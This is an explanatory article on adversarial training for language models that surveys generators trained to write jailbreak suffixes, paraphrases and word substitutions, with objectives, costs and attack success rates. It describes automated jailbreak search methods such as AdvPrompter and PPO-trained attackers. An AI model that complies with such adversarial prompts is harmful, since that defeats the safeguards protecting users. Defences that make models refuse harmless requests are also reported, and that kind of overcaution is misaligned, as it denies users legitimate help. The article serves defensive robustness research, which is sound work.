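# Adversarial training of language models with learned input perturbation generators

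## Adversarial training and the difficulty of applying it to text

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on the inputs that make it fail worst. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in the 2010s, after they found that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Language models have a comparable weakness. They may comply with a harmful request they would otherwise refuse if someone rewords it or appends a string of odd-looking text, an attack known as jailbreaking. They may also follow instructions that a stranger has planted in the web pages or emails they read, an attack known as prompt injection.

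One form of adversarial training for language models uses two models. The policy is the language model that developers want to make robust, treated as a probability distribution over responses given a prompt. The generator learns to edit or rewrite prompts so that the policy fails, and the policy then trains on those prompts. The generator is used because of the objective behind adversarial training and the difficulty of applying that objective to text.

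### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work has used:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is an input and its correct output, drawn from a data distribution D, and E is the average over such pairs. S(x) is the perturbation set, which contains every changed input x′ that an attacker may produce from x. L is the loss, which grows as the model does worse. The max inside the brackets is the inner maximisation, a search for the allowed input with the highest loss. The min outside is the outer minimisation, an update of θ that lowers the loss on those inputs.

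Ordinary training lowers the average loss over its examples, including any random edits that a developer adds to the data, while the min-max objective targets the loss on the worst allowed edit. Suppose that a prompt has three allowed edits, with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6. The average is 0.9, but the min-max objective uses the maximum, 1.6. If an update lowers the first two losses to 0 and 0.5 and leaves the third unchanged, the average falls to 0.7, but an attacker who can choose among the edits will choose the third, where the loss is still 1.6.

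If the worst-case loss is close to zero for every input, no allowed perturbation can fool the model. This guarantee is the main attraction of the formula, but it covers only the inputs in S(x) and holds only if the search finds the maximum. Practical search methods return a bad input without proving that it is the worst one, so the quality of the search matters as much as the size of the set.

### Why the method began with images

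An image is a list of numbers, each of which can be changed by a tiny amount. The usual perturbation set for images is a small ball around the original, containing every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. When ε is small enough, a person would give every image in the ball the same label, so y remains the correct answer for all of them.

Finding a bad image inside the ball is also cheap. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, simply moved every pixel by ε in that direction:

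$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

A perturbation with ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that a large image classifier gave to a photograph. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes this to neural networks behaving almost linearly. The change to each pixel has a tiny effect on the output, but the effects of many thousands of pixels add up to a large one when they all act in the same direction.

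They then trained on such images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and with a larger ε of 0.25, adversarial training reduced a network's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a control experiment, networks trained with random noise of the same size in place of the gradient still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the altered images, depending on the kind of noise. Random changes mostly cancel one another out, so even a large number of them may not produce a hard training example.

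Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent, which takes a series of smaller steps and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. They trained on the final image instead of the original. Their MNIST network classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack in their tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 45.8%, against 87.3% for unaltered images. When they started the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which is some evidence that the search was reliably finding strong attacks.

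Training with the weaker one-step search worked much worse. With a large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of images it produced and had no robustness to the multi-step search. The same problem occurs with text, where good searches require far more computation.

### What changes with text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can use a gradient to estimate which token substitutions might help, but can't follow it in small steps because no valid input lies a small distance from a given token. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes the search as a combinatorial problem whose number of solutions grows exponentially. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes.

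Unlike a small change to an image, a small edit to a text can change the correct answer. If a user asks about taking a drug with food, changing "with" to "without" may reverse the right advice, and training the policy to keep its old answer would then teach it an error. Much work on jailbreaks avoids this problem by aiming for safe output instead of an unchanged answer. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) contrasts the label invariance wanted from a classifier with the output safety wanted from a language model, which should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. Under this goal, perturbations no longer need to preserve meaning, but the perturbation set also loses its natural boundary. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) accordingly treats the search for jailbreaks as open to all possible inputs, whereas the older work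 on perturbations kept to bounded changes that preserve meaning.

The output is harder to judge as well. Burst (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, pointed out that failure is self-explanatory in classification, whereas generated language needs a more complex measure. A policy may write several hundred tokens, and different ones each time. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, build this into the objective for harmful requests:

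$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\tilde{x} \in A(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde{x})}\big[h(x,y)\big]\right]$$

The policy is π, A(x) is the perturbation set, and h(x, y) equals 1 if the response y gives real help with the harmful request x and 0 otherwise. The inner average is the probability that the policy complies with the edited prompt. Computing it exactly would mean considering every possible response, so developers sample a few responses and have a classifier or another language model judge them. Many training methods use a simpler substitute, the likelihood of one fixed refusal. A policy trained this way can learn to open with a refusal but still comply if its answer already begins with compliant words.

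Results in this field usually take the form of an attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage of test cases that elicit the unwanted behaviour from the model, as judged by a classifier:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i), b\big)$$

Here x₁ to x_N are the test cases, f_T(x_i) is the model's response of T tokens, and c is 1 if that response shows the behaviour b and 0 otherwise. Under older methods that searched a response for set phrases, the choice of T alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. A model may also have a low rate against one attack and a high rate against another, so *MixAT* (2025) adds an "at least one" rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in the test succeeds.

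### Searching over tokens, or perturbing embeddings

The direct approach is to run the discrete search separately for each prompt. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses gradients to shortlist token substitutions, tries them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. Mazeika and colleagues report that this method takes 20 minutes to produce one test case against a model of 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre processor. To make training feasible, they kept a pool of 180 test cases and improved a few of them by five search steps before each update of the model being trained, instead of starting afresh each time. Their method, R2D2, still needed 16 hours on eight A100s. It helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training, and they suggest that training may need several diverse attacks.

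Continuous adversarial training avoids the discrete search by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts tokens into before processing them. These numbers can be changed by small amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues add a vector of limited length to each token's embedding and adjust it by gradient steps, much as with images. They count 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the model for each adversarial example, against 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for R2D2, so the token search needs about 128 times as many passes. One update of the policy took 3.2 seconds with embeddings and 1,567.8 seconds with token search, although the token search used a batch four times as large. Latent adversarial training applies the same method deeper in the network, perturbing the activations that one layer passes to the next.

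Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on perturbed embeddings helps against both token search and rewritten prompts, even though a perturbed embedding generally matches no token that anyone could type. Fu and Wang (2026) partly explain this in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. For a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, they prove an upper bound on the error under attacks on the input itself. The bound falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same reasoning applies to a full language model.

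Experiments so far show large gaps between the methods. *MixAT* compares them on Zephyr-7B, an open model, using 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The persuasive rewriting attack in the table paraphrases a request using one of 40 set strategies. Where the table gives a range, it covers two versions of the model trained with the same kind of method.

| Training | What it perturbs | Estimated cost | Success of token search | Success of persuasive rewriting | At least one attack succeeds |
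|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| R2D2 | Tokens | $192 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| Continuous | Embeddings | $20 | 5.0–12.5% | 25.0–40.0% | 67.5–70.0% |
| Latent | Activations | $8 | 20.0–45.0% | 30.0–62.5% | 52.5–97.5% |
| MixAT | Rewritten prompts and their embeddings | $11 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

R2D2 stopped every token search but let through 65% of the persuasive rewrites. The model with the better of the two latent results lost general ability: its score on an easy science quiz fell from 81.0% to 31.7%. On another open model, Llama3-8B, continuous training cut the success rate of token search from 47.5% to 7.5%. The success rate of an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request went from 67.5% to 70.0%, a difference of one request.

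Hu and colleagues offer a reason for this pattern. Embedding perturbations can explore the neighbourhood of each training prompt well, but a request put into the past tense or translated into another language lies outside all of those neighbourhoods. MixAT addresses this by rewriting the prompt before perturbing its embeddings. Its zero in the table is for the kind of rewriting it trained on, so the 15.0% in the last column is more informative. All of these defences also made Zephyr-7B refuse more harmless requests. On a test of harmless requests that look suspicious, the original model answered 98.8%, the MixAT model 74.0% and the R2D2 model 33.6%.

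### A generator that learns to search

Rewriting prompts in advance takes little compute, but the rewrites become outdated as the policy learns. In one experiment, *MixAT* built all the adversarial examples against the original model and never updated them. For Llama3-8B, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. Developers therefore need new attacks throughout training, and token search requires a full run of computation for each one.

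Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a language model to write an adversarial suffix for any request it receives. They describe this as amortised optimisation. The generator solves many search problems during training, and what it learns lets it solve new problems of the same kind with little computation. The trained generator needs one or two seconds per prompt, where earlier methods took from 20 minutes to several hours. For 10,000 prompts, that is less than six hours of computing instead of at least 139 days, not counting the one-time training of the generator. The suffixes consist of real tokens and read as ordinary language, so the policy trains on text that someone could send.

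The generator replaces the inner maximisation in the min-max objective. Training adjusts the policy to lower its loss on x′ = g_φ(x), where g is the generator and φ its parameters, and adjusts φ to raise that loss. The substitution is exact only if the generator finds the worst edit for every prompt. If it always proposes the second of the three edits with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, the policy trains only on that edit, and the third, which an attacker would choose, never enters the training data.

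## How a model is trained to produce adversarial edits

A generator is usually an existing language model that has been trained further. Depending on its design, it may be able to replace only a few words of a prompt or write a whole new one. The model it learns to defeat is called its target. In much of the research, the target is a text classifier rather than a policy. A classifier assigns a probability to each label, so researchers can measure directly how much an edit lowers the probability of the correct label.

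### What generators take in and put out

The most restricted generators replace words. They are masked language models, networks that learned during pretraining to fill in blanks in a text. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one such model, BERT. They train only about 0.6 million of their version's 109.5 million parameters, in the part that turns BERT's internal representation into word predictions. The input is a text with a few positions marked for replacement. The output is a probability for each of 30,522 tokens at each of those positions.

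A fixed rule chooses the positions. It removes each token in turn and measures how much the target's confidence falls:

$$I(t_n) = C(y\mid x) - C(y\mid x\setminus t_n)$$

C is the probability that the target assigns to the correct label y, and x∖tₙ is the text without its n-th token. The attack replaces the K tokens with the highest scores, where K is 3 in the main experiments. It tries up to 40 candidates at each position and keeps those that lower the target's confidence most. In one example, replacing a full stop with the letter "g" changed a classifier's prediction from the correct label, with 92% confidence, to a wrong one, with 58% confidence.

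*Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* (Fang, Cheng et al., 2023) trains a generator to choose which word to edit next, but takes the replacement from a list of 50 synonyms. The generator chooses again after every edit, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. On a set of film reviews, it fooled a BERT classifier 91.4% of the time while changing 4.1% of the words.

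A paraphraser can change the whole sentence. In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) propose TPRL, a method whose generator takes a sentence and returns one of similar length and meaning. They started from FLAN-T5, a model that maps one text to another, and first trained it to paraphrase. They kept 96,073 of 560,550 sentence pairs, discarding those that shared more than half their words or had the shared words in much the same order, so the model learned from examples with large changes in wording.

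AdvPrompter, the generator that Paulus and colleagues trained, appends a suffix of up to 30 tokens to the request. The suffix is supposed to change the policy's behaviour without changing what the request asks for, but this sometimes fails. Paulus and colleagues describe a case in which the suffix turned a request for help with cyberbullying into a request for help recognising it. The policy gave a harmless answer, which a simple keyword check counted as a successful attack.

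The least restricted generators write the entire prompt. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early use of such a generator to test another language model. The generator received a short instruction and wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier judged whether the answers were offensive. Perez and colleagues report that the method found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They wanted well-formed questions in natural language because testing with nonsense strings reveals little about the failures that users will meet. An unrestricted generator can also rewrite an existing prompt, as can diffusion models, which refine a whole text over several passes.

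A prompt that has been freely rewritten may no longer ask for the same thing. Chen and colleagues compared original and altered harmful requests using an automatic similarity score that equals 1 for identical texts. Their word replacements scored between 0.96 and 0.99, while PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, scored between 0.44 and 0.60. Giving the generator more freedom therefore makes it less safe for a developer to assume that the correct response to the original prompt is still correct for the new one.

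### Why the loss does not pass through sampled words

Ideally, a generator would learn like any other neural network: training would compute how the target's loss changes with the generator's parameters φ, then move φ in the direction that raises the loss. But that calculation has to pass through the edited prompt, which consists of discrete tokens.

Suppose the generator gives "film" a probability of 0.50 and "movie" 0.30, and outputs the more probable word. A small change in φ moves these to 0.49 and 0.31. The output is still "film" and the target's loss is unchanged, so the derivative is zero. If φ keeps changing in the same direction, "movie" eventually becomes the more probable word and the output jumps to it. The derivative doesn't exist at that jump. Drawing a word at random according to the probabilities doesn't help, because the target still receives one whole word. *Boosting Naturalness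 of Language in Task-oriented Dialogues via Adversarial Training* (2020) identifies the same obstacle in a generator that writes dialogue.

Paulus and colleagues point out a separate problem for generators that write one token at a time. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a change near the start of a suffix affects everything after it. They compare this to a robot arm in which each joint must react to the movements of the joints before it. Even with a usable gradient, training through a long sampled text tends to be unstable.

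### Using the target's gradients

Straight-through Gumbel sampling replaces the missing derivative with an approximation. Let pᵢ be the generator's probability for token i, and let gᵢ be a random number drawn from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. Choosing the token with the largest value of log pᵢ + gᵢ gives exactly the same result, on average, as sampling from the probabilities directly. The method also computes a smooth version of this choice:

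$$z_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The weights zᵢ add up to 1. When the temperature τ is close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and when τ is large, the weight spreads evenly over the vocabulary. In the forward pass, the target receives only the token with the largest weight. The backward pass computes the gradient as if the target had received the weighted mixture z, which is differentiable with respect to φ. This gradient is only approximate because it describes the effect of blending tokens, while the target always receives whole ones.

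*Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020) trains a masked language model to produce adversarial edits. The generator's loss combines the target classifier's confidence in the correct label after the edit with a learned, differentiable estimate of edit distance. The attack assumes no access to the target's scores, so it computes gradients through a substitute classifier. A follow-up, *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (2021), reports that updating only the generator's last layers works better than updating all of them.

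In *Boosting Naturalness of Language*, adversarial training failed when it began immediately, because the generator had difficulty learning to fool its opponent. It worked consistently when it began after several epochs of ordinary training. The target also has to convert the mixture z into its own embeddings, which is simple only when the generator and target share a vocabulary.

*Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness* (Zhao and Mao, 2023) introduces GenerAT, a method that uses the gradient without sending it back through a sampled word. GenerAT pairs a classifier with a masked language model that shares its embedding layer. It processes each batch of training text as follows.

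1. The classifier reads the original text, and backpropagation gives the direction in embedding space that raises its loss.
2. GenerAT masks some words at random and adds a small step in that direction to the embeddings of the masked text.
3. The generator fills in the blanks from these shifted embeddings, which steers it towards words that should confuse the classifier.
4. The classifier trains on the original text and the edited text together.

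The first two steps resemble the one-step image attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, except that the generator then turns the perturbation into real words. GenerAT uses the gradient to change the generator's input, so it doesn't have to differentiate through the generator's output. It doesn't update the generator during the attack.

The classifier's training loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{detect}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}$$

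Three losses train the classifier. The first is the usual loss on the original text. The second trains the classifier to label each token of the edited text as original or replaced, a task called perturbed token detection. The third keeps the classifier's predictions on the two versions close together using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

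Zhao and Mao tested GenerAT on five tasks from AdvGLUE, a benchmark of adversarially altered texts that other researchers had built with 14 attack methods. GenerAT averaged 80.1% accuracy. The best earlier training method in their comparison averaged 45.7%, but it used BERT-large, while GenerAT started from the newer DeBERTa-v3-large. Ordinary fine-tuning of DeBERTa-v3-large already reached 66.9%, so GenerAT's training method accounts for about 13 points. The average was 71.1% with the adversarial edits but without token detection, and 73.7% with detection but without the adversarial steering and the KL term. Much of the gain therefore came from the extra labels for token detection, which need no manual annotation because the training process records which words the generator replaced.

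The method doesn't check whether edits preserve meaning. Zhao and Mao left out this check for efficiency, and because automatic similarity scores needed a different threshold for each dataset. In one of their examples, the two original questions are about an astronaut dying on the International Space Station. After editing, one question is about Mars and the other is about an "International Flight Station". A duplicate-question classifier would be wrong to give the edited pair the same label as the original.

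### Rewarding the generator for failures

Policy gradients need no derivative from the target. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whichever model is being trained, and here that is the generator. Training tries to maximise the average reward r(x′) over the edits that the generator proposes, where the reward is high if the target fails. The gradient of that average is:

$$\nabla_\varphi \sum_{x'} g_\varphi(x'\mid x)\,r(x') \;=\; \sum_{x'} r(x')\,\nabla_\varphi g_\varphi(x'\mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim g_\varphi}\big[r(x')\,\nabla_\varphi \log g_\varphi(x'\mid x)\big]$$

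The first step holds because φ affects how often the generator proposes an edit, but not the reward for that edit. The second step uses the identity ∇g = g ∇log g to turn the sum back into an average, which we can estimate by sampling. In practice, the generator proposes some edits, the target responds, and training raises the log-probability of each edit in proportion to its reward. The target can be a closed system, as long as someone can score its output.

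These estimates are noisy. Suppose three edits receive rewards of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. All three are positive, so training makes each edit more likely whenever it is sampled, even the worst one. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) reduces the noise by subtracting the average reward of all candidates for the same input. The rewards become −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and training then moves probability from the weakest edit to the strongest.

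Chen and colleagues train their word replacer with a reward equal to the drop in the target's confidence in the right label, optionally mixed with a score for similarity to the original. On three test sets where a BERT classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%, using 13 to 16 queries per text. The same search with an untrained BERT as the generator reduced accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%, so most of the drop came from the search, and training the generator added a little.

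For chat models, Chen and colleagues avoided generating a full reply at every training step by training the generator against Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters. They rewarded edits that made the classifier less confident of a prompt's true safety label. They then tested the edits on three chat models, using two judges to rate the replies. The trained generator led to fewer safe replies than the untrained one in all six combinations of model and judge. In five of them, the difference was about 5 percentage points or less, with standard errors between 2.6 and 3.8 points. The exception was GPT-3.5-Turbo judged by OpenAI's moderation service, where 42.0% of replies were safe with the trained generator, compared with 61.5% with the untrained one. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini, at least 84% of replies stayed safe. Chen and colleagues did not train the chat models on these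 edits, so the experiment tests the edits only as an attack.

None of the 99 combinations of reward, similarity weight and number of edits that were tested was consistently better. Four generators had the same score on the 50 prompts used for selection, but on other prompts they left from 2% to 22% of replies safe. A developer who picks a generator using a small validation set may easily miss the strongest one.

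TPRL applies reinforcement learning to whole sentences. Kassem and Saad use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the generator. Their reward gives equal weight to confusing the classifier and preserving the meaning:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - p_C(y\mid x')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MI}(x, x')$$

Here p_C(y | x′) is the classifier's probability for the true label. MI, or mutual implication, averages another language model's probabilities that the original implies the paraphrase and that the paraphrase implies the original. Kassem and Saad preferred this to the usual similarity scores, which rate "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as close although neither implies the other. They also penalised KL divergence between the generator and its version before reinforcement learning, which discourages it from producing incoherent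 text.

They then paraphrased the training data, threw out paraphrases with a mutual implication score below 50%, and trained new classifiers on the original and paraphrased examples together. This left few paraphrases, an average of 359 for a film-review dataset with 6,920 examples. Accuracy on adversarial paraphrases rose by 2.9 to 13.2 points across five classifiers but stayed below 50% for all five. Accuracy on the original test sets, which defences often reduce, rose in 19 of 23 comparisons, mostly by a point or less.

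Some of TPRL's paraphrases had the wrong label and would have trained the classifier on errors. Human annotators checked a sample of 36 and found that 72% still had the sentiment of the original, compared with 51.5% and 32.2% for two older methods on similarly small samples.

Paraphrases that targeted one classifier also helped others. DeBERTa-v3-large's accuracy on the film reviews rose from 94.9% to between 95.4% and 96.2%, depending on which of the five classifiers the generator had trained against. This suggests that the classifiers shared some weaknesses, and that a generator doesn't always have to be trained from scratch for each new model.

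Reinforcement learning worked less well for Paulus and colleagues, who tried PPO on their suffix generator before settling on another method. With PPO, the generator found a successful suffix when trained on a single request, but it failed to learn a general strategy across the dataset, and the attack success rate did not improve. They suggest this happened because the generator had about 32,000 tokens to choose from at every step and very few suffixes made the policy comply, so most samples carried little information about how to improve. TPRL's generator had an easier task, since it could already write good paraphrases and a classifier's confidence falls gradually, but it never learned an effective attack on a hate-speech dataset with BERT-base as the target.

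### Searching first and training on the results

If successful edits are rare, a developer can search for them separately and then train the generator to imitate them. In a simple version of this, Perez and colleagues sampled many questions from an untrained generator, kept those that drew harmful replies, and fine-tuned the generator to make such questions more likely. They also tried reinforcement learning, and a method that needs no training, in which they put some of the earlier questions into the generator's instructions as examples. They picked new examples at random each time to keep the questions varied.

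*No Offense Taken* (2023), which reuses these methods, puts five earlier questions into each instruction as examples. It chooses them with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the offensiveness score of the reply, so a question whose reply scores 0.1 higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

All of this depends on the untrained generator succeeding now and then by luck. AdvPrompter searches more actively, and it repeats the cycle of search and training. The search looks for a suffix q that makes the following quantity small:

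$$\mathcal{L}(x,q) = -\sum_{t} \tfrac{1}{t}\,\log \pi\big(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}\big)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{t} \log p_0\big(q_t \mid x, q_{<t}\big)$$

The first sum is small when the policy π is likely to respond to the request x with a fixed compliant answer y. The factor 1/t gives the most weight to the first few tokens, because a policy that opens with agreement tends to continue in the same way. The second sum penalizes unlikely text, meaning suffix tokens to which a separate, fixed language model p₀ assigns low probability. The number λ sets the weight of readability relative to success.

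In the search step, AdvPrompter builds a suffix for each request one token at a time. The generator proposes a few dozen likely next tokens, and AdvPrompter uses the policy's output probabilities to calculate how each would change the total. It keeps several of the better drafts and extends them all, because the best token now may lead to a poor suffix later. Because the generator proposes every candidate token, the resulting suffix is one it could plausibly have written.

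The training step uses supervised fine-tuning, the usual next-word training for language models, to teach the generator to produce the suffixes found by the search. This does not require differentiating through sampled text, because each suffix is now a fixed target. The improved generator then proposes better candidates for the next search. A store of the best suffixes so far lets the generator keep learning from earlier successes and preserves some variety.

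The penalty has a large effect on the text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage, so ordinary text scores low. Against Vicuna-7b, an open chat model, AdvPrompter's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, compared with about 91,000 for suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the token search. A simple filter can block text with such high perplexity, so a policy behind that filter gains little from training on it.

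AdvPrompter had more trouble with a policy that rarely failed. At least one of ten suffixes succeeded for 87.5% of new requests to Vicuna-7b, but for only 7.7% of those to Llama-2-7b-chat. When Paulus and colleagues first trained the generator on suffixes that worked against another Vicuna model, the Llama figure rose to 46.1%. Llama-2 had therefore appeared robust partly because the generator had failed to start learning. The same problem could arise in adversarial training, where the policy becomes harder to defeat as it learns.

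### Training the policy on the generator's output

In 2024, Paulus and colleagues used their trained generators to write 2,000 adversarial prompts for each of two language models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b. They then fine-tuned each model for one epoch to refuse these prompts. The share of held-out requests on which a single attack succeeded fell from 43.3% to 0.9% for Vicuna-7b and from 58.7% to 0.0% for Mistral-7b. With six attempts per request, it fell from 81.8% to 3.8% for Vicuna-7b and from 93.3% to 1.9% for Mistral-7b. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 47.1% to 46.9% for Vicuna-7b and from 59.4% to 59.1% for Mistral-7b.

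These attack rates are weak evidence of general robustness. The test requests were new, but the suffixes came from the same generator that wrote the training data, and that generator had learned to defeat the old version of the policy. The policy only needed to recognise one style of suffix. All 2,000 examples had a refusal as the answer, so a policy could do well by refusing any request with that kind of suffix, including harmless ones, and a multiple-choice test would not detect this.

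Paulus and colleagues tested the updated policies harder by training the generator further against them. Its success rate was then about a third of what the same training achieved against the original policies. The fine-tuning had made the policies more robust, but they were still much more vulnerable than expected from the near-zero figures. They did not run a second cycle. Mądry and colleagues had found the same problem in image classifiers trained on a weak attack.

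### Cost, access, fluency and variety

The reported compute requirements are hard to compare directly because the targets range from small classifiers to chat models with billions of parameters. The methods also measure fluency in different ways.

| Method | Needed from the target | Training effort | Fluency | Possible edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through Gumbel sampling | Gradients, or a substitute model's | A backward pass through the target for each update | Depends on the masked language model | Word replacements |
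| GenerAT | Gradients and a shared embedding layer | One V100 processor, including the classifier's training | No check on meaning | Replacements at random positions |
| RL-ATTACK | A confidence score | About 16,800 training prompts, seen once | No check on grammar, and some misspellings | Replacement of a few tokens |
| TPRL | Probability of the true label | 30 epochs of reinforcement learning | A grammar classifier accepts about 86–87% | Whole-sentence paraphrases |
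| AdvPrompter | Output probabilities | About 16 hours on two A100 processors | Average perplexity of 7 to 87, depending on the policy | Suffixes |

The need for access to the policy's parameters seriously limits an outside attacker, but it matters less for a developer, who has them and can compute any gradient. Developers may still prefer to avoid gradients, because evaluating a policy takes less memory than backpropagating through it. Paulus and colleagues also argue that gradients are of limited use when the suffix has to be readable, since so few tokens would fit anyway. Their search evaluates 48 candidates for each new token, while AutoDAN, an earlier method for readable suffixes, needed about 2,048.

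The main advantage of policy gradients is that the reward can depend on what the target model actually writes. Perez and colleagues used a classifier to score the harmfulness of the chatbot's full reply and rewarded their generator accordingly. AdvPrompter only raises the probability of one prepared answer, and a high probability for its opening words does not guarantee a harmful reply. When Paulus and colleagues replaced their keyword check with a stricter judge based on GPT-4, the measured success rates of all the attacks fell by about 10 to 15%. Judging full replies takes more compute because the target model has to generate one for every edit. Chen and colleagues avoided this by training against a safety classifier.

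None of these objectives directly rewards variety. If one edit earns 0.9 and another 0.8, the average reward is highest when the generator always proposes the first. The policy then never trains on the second edit, which may be nearly as dangerous. Penalties for moving away from the starting model, random sampling and a store of past successes all help preserve variety. AdvPrompter kept some variety. On Vicuna-7b, one attempt succeeded for 33.4% of new requests and ten attempts for 87.5%, which would be impossible if it wrote the same suffix each time. But all of these attempts were still short, readable suffixes. Training the generator alongside the policy also encourages some variety, because an edit that the policy has learned to handle no longer earns a reward.

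## Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

The developer needs to know the correct response to an edited prompt before training the policy on it. A meaning-preserving edit leaves the correct response unchanged, while a counterfactual edit changes it by slightly altering a feature that determines the answer. A generator that searches for prompts on which the policy fails may produce both kinds of edit.

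### A target for each edited prompt

The usual min-max objective compares the policy's response to x′ with y, the correct output for the original prompt x. Counterfactual edits need a target t(x′) that depends on the edited prompt:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(\theta, x', t(x')\big)\right]$$

If the edit preserves the meaning, then t(x′) = t(x) = y and the formula is the same as before. A language model's target may be a set of acceptable responses or a rule such as "answer the question" or "refuse", and is rarely one fixed text.

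Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning end a running program. The table shows two edits of the question, with made-up losses for a policy that performs badly on the rewording.

| Prompt | Correct response | Loss if the old target is kept | Loss with t(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | How to end it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| What command ends a running Python process? | How to end it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
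| How do I start a Python process? | How to start it | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With the old target, the inner maximisation picks the last prompt, although the policy answered it correctly. The update then teaches the policy to explain how to end a process when someone wants to start one. With t(x′), the inner maximisation picks the rewording, where the policy has a real weakness.

This mistake is likely to be common because the search selects for high loss, and a good policy has a high loss against the old answer whenever an edit changes the right answer. Limiting the size of the edit may not help, since in this example the harmless rewording replaces most of the words while the edit that changes the answer replaces only one.

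### When every training edit keeps the meaning

Training can also go wrong when the targets are mostly correct but none of the edits is counterfactual. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) studied classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained them with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with synonyms and keeps the original label.

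After this training, synonym attacks on BERT succeeded 11% of the time, down from 36%. But BERT also became worse at detecting real changes in meaning. When an attacker replaced one word with its antonym, BERT wrongly kept its old answer 63% of the time, up from 56%. For RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, this figure rose from 56% to 67%. BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

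Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found the same trade-off in image classifiers (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). They made small changes to images that altered the class human labellers gave them. The changes stayed within the range where the classifier provably could not change its answer, so its answer for the altered images was guaranteed to be wrong.

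Chen, Ji and Evans reduced the problem by training on both kinds of edit. One version of their method adds this term to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \alpha\, d(x, x_{\text{syn}}) + \beta \max\big(0,\; m - d(x, x_{\text{ant}})\big)$$

Here d is the distance between the classifier's internal representations of two texts, and α and β are weights. The first part pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the second pushes the antonym version away until the distance reaches m. After this training, antonym attacks on BERT succeeded 35.5% of the time, down from 57.5% after ordinary training, and synonym attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time, down from 36.6%. The improvement against synonym attacks was only about two-fifths of SAFER's.

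### Counterfactually augmented data

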